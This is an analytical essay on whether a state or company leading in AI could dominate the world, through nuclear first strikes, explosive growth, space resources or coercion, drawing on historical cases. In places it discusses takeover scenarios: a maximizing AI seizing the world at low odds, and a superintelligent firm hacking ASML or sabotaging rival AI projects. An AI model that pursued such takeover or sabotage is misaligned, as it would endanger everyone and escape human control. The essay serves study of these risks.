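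Failures that affect many weapons at once can also help the attacker. Suppose a cyberattack has a 99% chance of disabling the whole command system, so that none of 100 weapons can launch, and a 1% chance of failing, so that all of them arrive. Each weapon still has a 99% chance of being stopped, and on average one still gets through. But the chance that none arrives is 99%, compared with 37% if the weapons failed independently. In the remaining 1% of cases, the attacker loses a hundred cities instead of one or two. Submarines create the same problem on a smaller scale. Winter-Levy estimates that one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine may mean missing all 200.

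The attacker would have no good way to measure p. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.9995, it would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. It could not practise by attacking the enemy's submarines, and a trial attack on the real command network might start the war. It could run millions of simulations, but they would all contain the same mistakes about anything the enemy had hidden. If there were a 10% chance that such a mistake would ruin the plan, the chance of success could not exceed 90%.

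World conquest also requires success against every nuclear power. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. If an attacker had a 95% chance of success against each of eight states, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of succeeding against all eight would be about 66%. It could attack them one at a time, but the first attack would warn the others.

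### How much damage a leader would accept

Pimpale's definition depends heavily on what counts as "unacceptable". Many academic strategists think a first strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage of a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

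A leader who would accept some losses needs a much lower p. With 300 weapons and p = 0.983, about five would get through on average, and the chance of more than ten arriving would be only about 1% if the failures were independent. That is still hard to achieve, but much easier than the 0.9998 needed for a 95% chance of losing nothing. Nobody can calculate in advance how many cities a ruler would give up for control of the world, and a dictator who felt safe in a bunker might choose differently from a president who faced an election.

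Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an adviser who said that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this claim, which nobody could check, the president would have to order an attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the risks countries take with AI in the nuclear domain will depend on both its actual progress and their beliefs about that progress. A government could therefore doubt a real ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, or wrongly believe it had one.

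### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Most of the case for continued deterrence depends on countermeasures, which take time. Winter-Levy says the important comparison is between how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. A country can put up nets and dummy launchers within weeks or months, but a new class of submarine takes well over a decade. If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in six months, rival states would have to rely on the quick measures and on whatever they had already built.

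Rival governments might not know that they should respond. If the leading government used a better AI to analyse pictures and recordings it already had, or to search for flaws in command software, nothing would change outside its computers. These two methods would therefore gain the most from a very fast improvement in AI, while missile defence and ocean-wide sensors would still need a visible building programme. But the two methods also depend the most on hidden information and are hard to test, so the leader would still have doubts about them however quickly its AI improved.

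Lalwani says that a fast takeoff could change her conclusion about deterrence, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could endanger it. The two sides therefore disagree less about today's weapons than about how much one country could invent, build and learn to trust before the others noticed. If progress is gradual, Fearon and the *Foreign Affairs* essay have much the stronger case. If an intelligence explosion lasts months, a disarming strike becomes conceivable, though the attacker would still need equipment in the right places and would have to rely on a plan it had never tried.

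Attempts to preserve deterrence could also be dangerous. A state that feared losing its command system might let junior officers launch missiles, or shorten the launch procedure. Either change would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental war more likely. The state leading in AI could then suffer a nuclear attack even if it had never decided to disarm anyone.

### Coercion without disarming

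A state could also try to coerce rivals that still had their nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more has an advantage, and few rulers care about anything more than keeping power in their own country.

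Economic strength has done little to overcome nuclear deterrence so far. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has trouble getting either country to give way on matters its government considers vital. Sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record against nuclear powers. AI could make all three more effective, but a government that expected to lose everything could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons.

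The leader would find it easier to subdue the more than 180 countries that have no nuclear weapons. AI could improve its targeting and let it disable their communications, though Fearon guesses that once several states had the technology, it would help defenders more than invaders. Some of these countries have nuclear-armed allies, who would have to decide whether to risk their own cities to defend them. Others might start building nuclear weapons in response. At best, the leader would achieve hegemony over most of the world but not a singleton, because a few nuclear states would stay independent.

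A government with advanced AI could also make demands too small to be worth a nuclear war. A rival might give up a disputed island one year and a share of its satellite orbits the next, and find after twenty years that it had little left to defend. AI could help plan the sequence of demands or spread distrust inside the rival country. Nuclear weapons offer poor protection against gradual subversion, because a government may not know whom to retaliate against when its own citizens stop obeying it. But these methods take time, which would let the rival's own AI catch up, and each success would warn other countries.

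Nuclear weapons deter attacks on a country's own territory better than they deter actions elsewhere. A ruler's threat to start a nuclear war to save his capital might be believed, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to start one over mines on the Moon or factories in another country. A state with a large lead in AI could therefore take most of the world's new wealth while leaving its nuclear rivals' territory alone.

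## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without war

A country might also come to dominate its rivals without attacking them or their nuclear weapons, by growing its economy until theirs were negligible in comparison. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considering only the economics and not whether other countries would intervene by force. He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI, either the United States or China, probably could outgrow all the others, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

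He has two arguments. One is that growth would keep speeding up after AGI, which could turn a modest economic lead into an enormous one. The other is that a country could take resources nobody uses yet, above all the sunlight in space.

### How accelerating growth widens a gap

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same size ratio. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by 3% a year, the American economy will still be eight times the size of Britain's in a century.

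Davidson's model makes the growth rate itself rise with the size of the economy:

dY/dt = aY²

Here Y is output and a is a constant. The percentage growth rate is aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts at Y₀ follows the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

The table takes a = 1 and starting sizes of 1 and 0.8.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
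| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

At time 1 the larger economy would be infinite and the smaller one would have reached 4. No real economy could follow this curve to its end, because matter and energy are finite and factories take time to build. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that such equations can still be informative about the years before growth meets physical limits.

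If two economies follow the same path of accelerating growth, with the smaller one a fixed number of years behind, the ratio between their outputs rises because output doubles more times in those years. For example, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3% a year. If output later doubled every two years, it would double seven times in those 14 years, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

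To produce 99% of world output, a country would need growth that keeps accelerating, or a rival that starts very late. Fast growth at a steady rate would not be enough. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But once the rival was also doubling every year, the ratio would stay at four.

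### Why growth might accelerate

According to Davidson, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. He thinks the most useful explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880 because people there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since then.

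AI and robots could restore the loop, because a country could use its output to build more workers. If it doubled its factories, machines and robots, it could run a second copy of everything and double its output. If better technology also made each factory twice as productive, output would quadruple.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate that growth would accelerate even if new ideas kept getting harder to find and doubling all the machines and robots, with no change in technology, raised output only 1.6-fold. Their second model leaves out new technology altogether. In that model, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year if the computing needed to replace one worker cost $15,000. This growth is fast but steady, so two countries with the same AI would both get richer without the relative gap between them widening.

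### Robots that build robots

For one country to outgrow the rest of the world, its AI has to act on the physical world. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill distinguish three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast the second phase could go. He used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, replaced the workers with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The system could double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because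 there would be no one to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they make.

Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 estimate for full automation is similar, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject. These figures assume no new technology. Binder's central estimate in that series falls to between four and eight months with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods of any period since 1947. Fruit flies can double their total weight in one to three days, according to a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*. Forethought suggests that industry might expand as fast if people could build useful robots that reproduced at that rate, but nobody knows how to build one.

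The first doubling of total output would take much longer than later ones, because hardly any automated industry exists yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models automated industry as a small sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives part of the old economy's output every year. If a country put 20% of its GDP into such a sector, reinvestment doubled the sector every year, and each dollar of annual output required four dollars of capital, the new sector would match the old economy after nearly four years, doubling total output. Total output would have tripled after nearly five.

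Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's suppliers of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, could supply enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. This estimate assumes that people run the factories and that few robots help build other robots, so superintelligent managers might increase production faster.

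China could have an advantage in building robot factories even if it were behind in AI. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build there if cost is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose the United States got the necessary AI seven months before China, and each country started building as soon as it had the AI. The Chinese factories would open 13 to 16 months after the American start, and the American ones after 24 months or more. The United States could avoid falling behind by converting car plants instead, which takes 6 to 10 months.

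High profits would attract investors. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. But the number of robots could not double every six weeks unless the supply of gears, factories and electricity grew just as fast.

### Minerals, energy and land

Binder does not expect a shortage of minerals to stop the growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

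Land could be a tighter limit for a single country. The United States uses energy at an average rate of about 3 terawatts. Solar farms that produced 10 watts per square metre would have to cover about 3% of the country to supply that much, and after energy use had doubled five times they would have to cover about all of it. Greater efficiency might allow one or two more doublings, and nuclear power many more. But a country that relied on solar power could grow only about 30-fold to 100-fold before it had to use the oceans, space or other countries' territory.

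### The dispute over explosive growth

Economists usually define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. In 2021 Davidson put the probability of this happening this century at more than 10%. That estimate combined a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive with a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. If the chance of such AI arriving were now 80%, the same calculation would give about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 were about even, but warned against high confidence. Most economists are more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100.

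The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, considered 30% growth very unlikely. It would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years, and nothing like it has ever happened. He also argued that the things an economy does badly limit its growth more than the things it does well. Farming, for example, has improved so much that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Food has become cheap as a result, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. Computers have also improved very quickly for decades without making the whole economy grow faster.

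Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much these bottlenecks would matter. Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1 and the two halves of the economy have equal weight, output rises by a factor of

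2^(σ/(1−σ))

Davidson used σ = ⅔, which gives 4. Jones's figure implies a σ of about 0.37.

The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If its output quadrupled and everyone else's stayed the same, its share would be 57%. So even if bottlenecks of the kind Jones describes kept growth from accelerating endlessly, one country could still produce more than all the others combined, at least until they adopted the same technology.

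GDP is also a poor measure of power. Jones's examples of bottlenecks include restaurant meals, journeys and the healing of broken bones, none of which would limit how many drones a country could build. But he also expects delays from slow experiments and from workers and owners who would lose from the change, and these could delay weapons too.

Regulation could keep growth down everywhere, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally require lasting global cooperation. Regulation in only some countries would make it easier for another country to outgrow them.

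### Trade, suppliers and copying

The simple model leaves out trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so if the United States refused to trade, the other 75% of the world economy could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson infers that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. A similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States over 70%, or China about two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries. Its share later fell as other countries industrialised, partly by copying British methods, so its history is better evidence that a country can pull ahead than that it can stay ahead.

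An American-led bloc is already at about the required size. Davidson's rounded figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, for a total of 50.5%. Without Canada the total would be 48.5%, so even a small member could demand major concessions for staying. If the bloc did outgrow everyone else, several governments would share power, and the bloc would not be a singleton unless they merged or one came to control the rest.

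Suppliers of essential goods could bargain in the same way. No country can make advanced chips alone, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. At 3% growth, recovery would take 37 years, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A country that expected such growth might accept the loss, threaten to accept it to get better terms, or reduce its dependence gradually.

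Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 helped others make similar systems, and a buyer can take a robot apart to learn how it works. American AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to work with foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. If American AI taught German workers to build advanced robots in Germany, production of the next generation of robots would start there too.

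To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales, including to other democracies. Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would do so. He thinks a more likely candidate is a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the state, or an American-led bloc that extended its chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

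He also considers whether members of a bloc would fear being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This might deter countries from forming a coalition, but it is less of a problem for a single country, whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

### Whether a lead of months would be enough

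Kokotajlo objected that copying would not speed up nearly as much as research, a point he had also made in 2019. If one country were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, it would make 50 years of ordinary military progress in six months. Rivals without comparable AI would take months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. Spies would learn less, because machines would hold most of the secrets. He thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

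Davidson replied that other countries would also have AI, either rented from the leader or bought from a competitor a few months behind. If AI made invention 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much, since people copying an invention start with more clues. He agreed that six months could be an enormous gap while software was improving explosively. But once that improvement slowed, rivals would soon have AI nearly as good, so the leader would have to own more than half of the world's useful factories and machines by then.

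The table shows how fast the leader's capital would have to double to equal everyone else's before its lead ran out. It assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. For the countries, it uses shares of world output because shares of capital are harder to measure. The company is Davidson's example, a business with $1 trillion of capital in a world that has $400 trillion.

| Leader | Growth needed | Doubling time with a 6-month lead | Doubling time with a 24-month lead |
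|---|---|---|---|
| United States (25%) | 3-fold | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| China (20%) | 4-fold | 3 months | 12 months |
| Israel (about 0.5%) | 200-fold | 24 days | 3.1 months |
| Company with $1 trillion | 400-fold | 21 days | 2.8 months |

These requirements are too lenient because they are based on the assumption that all existing capital can already copy itself. In the earlier example, a country that started with almost no automated industry and doubled it every year took nearly five years to triple its output. The recent American lead of about seven months over China would be too short unless superintelligence soon made industry double within weeks, or the leader found a way to hold its rivals back.

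Kokotajlo thinks the first of these is possible. He expects the explosions in software and industry to overlap, and puts the probability that superintelligent AI could develop nanomachines in under three months between 5% and 50%. Davidson accepts that the chance is above 5%, but finds it hard to know whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon. He came to think a single company might outgrow the world more easily than he had first believed, though he would still bet against it.

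They also disagreed about suppliers. Kokotajlo suggested that a company with superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-place company instead. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leading company could sabotage rival AI projects, because ASML would then have no other company to wait for.

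### Taking resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson's second argument is that a country capturing the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

Whether this would make a country dominant depends on how states divided the new resources. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, which would leave the balance unchanged. It would get more if it arrived first and could keep others out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, so keeping others out would work only if they accepted the breach or could not prevent it.

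Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. When it runs out of things to invent, other countries will gradually copy its technology and catch up. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, they will remain far poorer even with the same technology. Davidson is more confident that a country could use space to keep its dominance than to gain it.

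### From wealth to political control

If one country produced 99% of the world's output, its government would still not rule the countries that produced the other 1%. They could keep their own laws, taxes and armies. If the leading country's companies owned factories in Germany, the German government could tax them or take them over, and the leading country would need some way to stop it.

A country that had outgrown the rest could threaten to withhold medicines, chips or AI that others had come to depend on, or it could switch its factories to making weapons. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and would need very few soldiers. Both methods are coercion, even if no one fires a shot, and a nuclear state could respond with a threat of its own. Sam Winter-Levy raised this objection with Davidson, who admitted that he had overlooked nuclear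 deterrence. Davidson replied that so large an economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably overcome deterrence at some point, but he called this more speculative.

The leading country might be able to buy other governments' consent with a small share of its income. If it had 99% of world output, it could nearly double everyone else's income by giving away 1% of its own. In return, it could ask other governments to accept inspections, give up certain weapons and let it decide who could build advanced AI. Many might agree, especially if they expected to fall further behind. But a ruler who cared more about his own power than about his country's income could refuse, and the leading country would then have to tolerate an independent state or force it to submit.

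Kokotajlo accepted that economic growth would not be enough in the long run. He thought a country that outgrew the others would eventually have to conquer their territory or take the resources of space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

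## Whether a government with the advantage would use it

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. No other government has alone had so powerful a weapon, so these four years are the closest test of what a government with a decisive lead in AI might do. But they are weaker evidence of American self-restraint than they seem, because for most of the period the United States could not have defeated even the Soviet Union with the bombs it had.

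### How many bombs the United States had

Very few Americans knew the size of the stockpile, and President Harry Truman was shocked to learn how small it was. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

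Published counts still differ. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures than the American government later declassified.

| Year | Gartner's count | Declassified government count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |

In early 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven atomic bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. A well-trained team needed two days to put one together, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had 32 working aircraft that could carry the main type of bomb and six crews qualified to fly atomic missions.

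In September 1945, when the United States had material for one or two atomic bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. Its planners assumed that the country had to be ready to attack any other world power or combination of powers. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the request was excessive.

### What the planners thought the bombs could do

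By early 1949 the American war plan, code-named Trojan, called for 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. A committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied what would happen if every bomb reached its target. In May, Harmon, Rice and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and could kill 2.7 million people. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight and would do little to stop the Soviet army's first advance into western Europe and the Middle East.

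This forecast was plausible because the Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people, ten times as many as the committee expected the bombs to kill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted the conclusions, though they regarded the psychological ones as informed opinion. The committee still thought that using the bomb early in a war would bring very great advantages, provided that armies and propaganda quickly exploited the shock.

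The committee also assumed that half of the bombs would land within 3,000 feet (900 metres) of their targets. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay had ordered his bomber crews to make a practice attack near Dayton, Ohio, at night and from combat altitude. In 303 simulated attacks, the average error was about 10,000 feet. The crews' maps of Dayton dated from before the war but were better than their maps of the Soviet Union.

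American planners believed that the Soviet Union could overrun most of Europe in about 45 days. The United States had few soldiers left to stop it, or to occupy the country afterwards. The army, including its air forces, had shrunk from 8.3 million people during the Second World War to under a million by mid-1947. An American attack might therefore have killed millions of people and lost western Europe without removing Stalin.

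### The Baruch Plan and the calls for an ultimatum

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. If Stalin had accepted, he would have stopped his own programme while the United States still had its bombs.

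When the plan failed, the United States did not try to impose it. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes American policy in the following months as "watchful waiting", which gave way to containment in 1947. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb. The United States supplied the city by air and did not threaten to bomb Moscow to get the roads reopened.

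Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should be prepared to go to war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in, and thought that even a war would be less terrible than one fought after both sides had the bomb. Russell later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favored an attack even after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. After his death, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

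The idea of preventive war also spread beyond intellectuals. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that it became widespread, but that American leaders were often cryptic about it because they believed their country should never strike first. According to a book review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg argued that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators. That month, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

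### Lack of means and lack of will

Until 1948 the United States had perhaps a dozen or two atomic bombs and few ways to deliver them, so even a government eager for conquest would have had to wait. The fact that it did not attack in those years therefore doesn't show whether Truman would have resisted an easy victory.

But the lack of means was partly a choice. The government could have built bombs faster and kept a larger army, but it gave in to public pressure to bring the soldiers home. For the 1950 financial year, it offered the armed forces $17–18 billion when the Joint Chiefs had asked for $29 billion. Nobody in authority was preparing to rule the world. The planners of 1947 did not know what a war was supposed to achieve, so they assumed the aim would be to push the Soviet Union back to its 1939 borders.

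Truman also had doubts about the bomb itself. His scruples could keep him from starting a war, but they had less effect on military planning. In May 1948 he asked for a war plan that didn't use the bomb, partly because the American people might not allow its use for aggressive purposes. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request.

The early 1950s are a better test of whether the United States would use its advantage. Gartner counts 369 American bombs in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful and no good way to deliver them to the United States. NSC-68, a secret policy review of that year, considered a surprise attack and rejected it. It argued that the bombs probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, warned that the Soviet Union might take most of Europe and Asia, and said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.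 President Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war again in 1954, when the American arsenal was several times larger. Moral objections clearly had some influence, but the officials who raised them also believed that the attack would fail. We do not know what they would have decided if it had been certain to succeed with few losses.

American planners also thought they had more time than they did, because they had expected the first Soviet bomb by 1952. A government that expects to lose its lead in AI within six months can't put off a terrible decision the way one that expects years of monopoly can.

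### When one power did conquer the others

The kingdom of Qin had an advantage over its six main rivals and used it to conquer them one after another between 230 and 221 BCE, making its king the first emperor of China. Its rulers continued even when one campaign went badly. Sima Qian, a historian who wrote about a century later, says that Qin invaded Chu, the largest rival, with 200,000 men and lost, then invaded again with 600,000 and won. The last rival, Qi, surrendered almost without fighting.

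Qin gained that advantage gradually. From about 356 BCE, the minister Shang Yang reorganised the kingdom for war by registering households for tax and military service and awarding ranks for success in battle. Qin then spent more than a century taking land from its neighbours. Its victory shows that a ruler may well want to conquer every rival within reach, but we can learn little from it about a breakthrough that takes a few months.

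The Spanish conquests were much faster. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo compared these conquests with those of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515. He concluded that a small force with moderately better technology and more experience could take over a large region by exploiting local quarrels. An AI, or a group that controlled one, might therefore not need to be far ahead in everything.

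The Spanish conquests in the Americas depended heavily on disease and allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor. In the Andes, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor some years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a civil war between two of his sons. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520 and killed several hundred of his men. When he came back to besiege it, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala.

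Kokotajlo's best answer to the point about disease is the example of Albuquerque, because the people of the Indian Ocean had no special vulnerability to European germs. But Portugal controlled only ports and some sea routes, and never ruled India. The point about allies partly supports Kokotajlo, because a government with better AI could also help some countries against others, and so might not have to fight the whole world at once.

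Cortés decided to conquer Mexico without orders from Spain. The governor of Cuba, who had given him permission to explore and trade, tried to stop him from sailing, but he left anyway. The Spanish crown accepted the result afterwards. A government's restraint does little to prevent a conquest if one of its commanders, or a company that works for it, can act alone and present it with a success.

### How often one power has dominated

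Anyone who looks only at famous conquerors will conclude that states always use their advantages. William Wohlforth and eight colleagues avoided this problem in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), which covers whole systems of states over more than 2,000 years. The theory holds that states will arm and form alliances against any state that becomes too strong, so that a balance returns. They tested it with eight case studies from outside modern Europe:

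- Assyria and its neighbours
- the Greek cities and Persia
- the rise of Rome in the eastern Mediterranean
- the Roman constitution and Rome's expansion
- ancient India
- the Chinese kingdoms that Qin conquered
- the states of the Americas
- East Asia from 1300 to 1900

They found no general tendency towards balance. Dominance by one power was about as common as a balance among several. States often failed to unite because each hoped the others would do the fighting, or because they were unsure who the real threat was. Many also found it hard to copy the institutions that had made the leader strong. An inability to govern what it had conquered, or the arrival of new powers from outside the region, often limited the leader.

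This makes a world ruled by one state seem less strange than it would if we knew only the history of modern Europe. No new powers could arrive from outside a global empire, and AI might make a large empire easier to govern. However, the study counts hegemony as dominance, even when it falls short of direct rule. Korea paid tribute to Ming China but kept its own kings, and the Ming gave up Vietnam in 1427 after occupying it for twenty years. None of these empires covered the world or had to conquer a state with nuclear weapons.

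### Bostrom's reasons for restraint

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives America's nuclear monopoly as an example of an advantage that a state did not use to form a singleton. He thinks the United States could in theory have built up its arsenal and then threatened or attacked any country that tried to make a bomb, but that the moral, economic, political and human consequences would have been too severe. He gives three other reasons why people might not use a decisive advantage: they have a limited appetite for gain, they are uncertain whether the plan will work, and they have trouble trusting one another. He thinks all four reasons would hold back a machine less than they hold back people.

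A government with AI falls between the two. Its leaders would still have human desires and fears, but the AI could supply the advice, the weapons and much of the labour.

#### Limited appetite

A president who already has wealth, fame and power may not want to risk them for more. Let S be the value a ruler places on his present position and W the value he would place on ruling the world, and count losing everything as zero. If he cares only about the average result, he will attack when his chance of success, p, satisfies

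p > S ÷ W

If waiting carries a probability q that a rival will take everything from him, the condition becomes

p > (1 − q) × S ÷ W

| Value of present position, compared with ruling the world | Chance of success needed if waiting is safe | Chance needed if waiting carries a 50% risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |

The machines Bostrom worries about belong in the bottom row. A system designed to produce as much of something as possible would value the whole world far more than part of it, so it might try to take it over even with a small chance of success. Most politicians are probably nearer the top row, and advice from an AI would not by itself make them greedier.

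But AI could make them more afraid, and fear could lead them to accept worse odds. In the last column, a contented ruler who would normally demand a 90% chance of success would accept 45% if he thought his rival had a 50% chance of conquering him. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology because falling behind seemed worse. The same fear could persuade a government to strike even if it had no wish for an empire.

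#### Uncertainty

Truman's advisers could not reliably predict whether 133 bombs would defeat the Soviet Union. A superintelligent adviser might compare thousands of plans and find one much more likely to succeed. But the government would still be unsure what weapons a rival might have hidden.

Some leaders would attack despite the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that officials in a crisis may rely too heavily on a machine's judgement. Uncertainty restrains only leaders who recognise it, so it will not stop a president who believes that a plan with a 50% chance of success has a 95% chance.

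#### Internal coordination

Bostrom points out that people who plan to seize power have to fear that outsiders might infiltrate their group and that a smaller group of insiders might overthrow them. An American attack in 1949 would have required the cooperation of Congress, the scientists, the bomb assemblers, the bomber crews and the British, whose airfields the bombers needed. Any of them might have refused or warned the newspapers.

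AI could weaken this restraint more than any of the others. If machines plan the campaign, fly the drones and guard the headquarters, a president needs far fewer people to agree. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons and strategic decisions by AI is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". The restraint would last longer if the systems still needed engineers and technicians, some of whom could refuse to run them. And with fewer people involved, each would have more reason to fear betrayal by the others.

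#### Cost

A government that attacked a nuclear state now would risk losing its own cities, a danger Truman did not face in 1949. Unless AI removed that danger, attempting conquest would be likely to do the attacker far more harm than it would have then.

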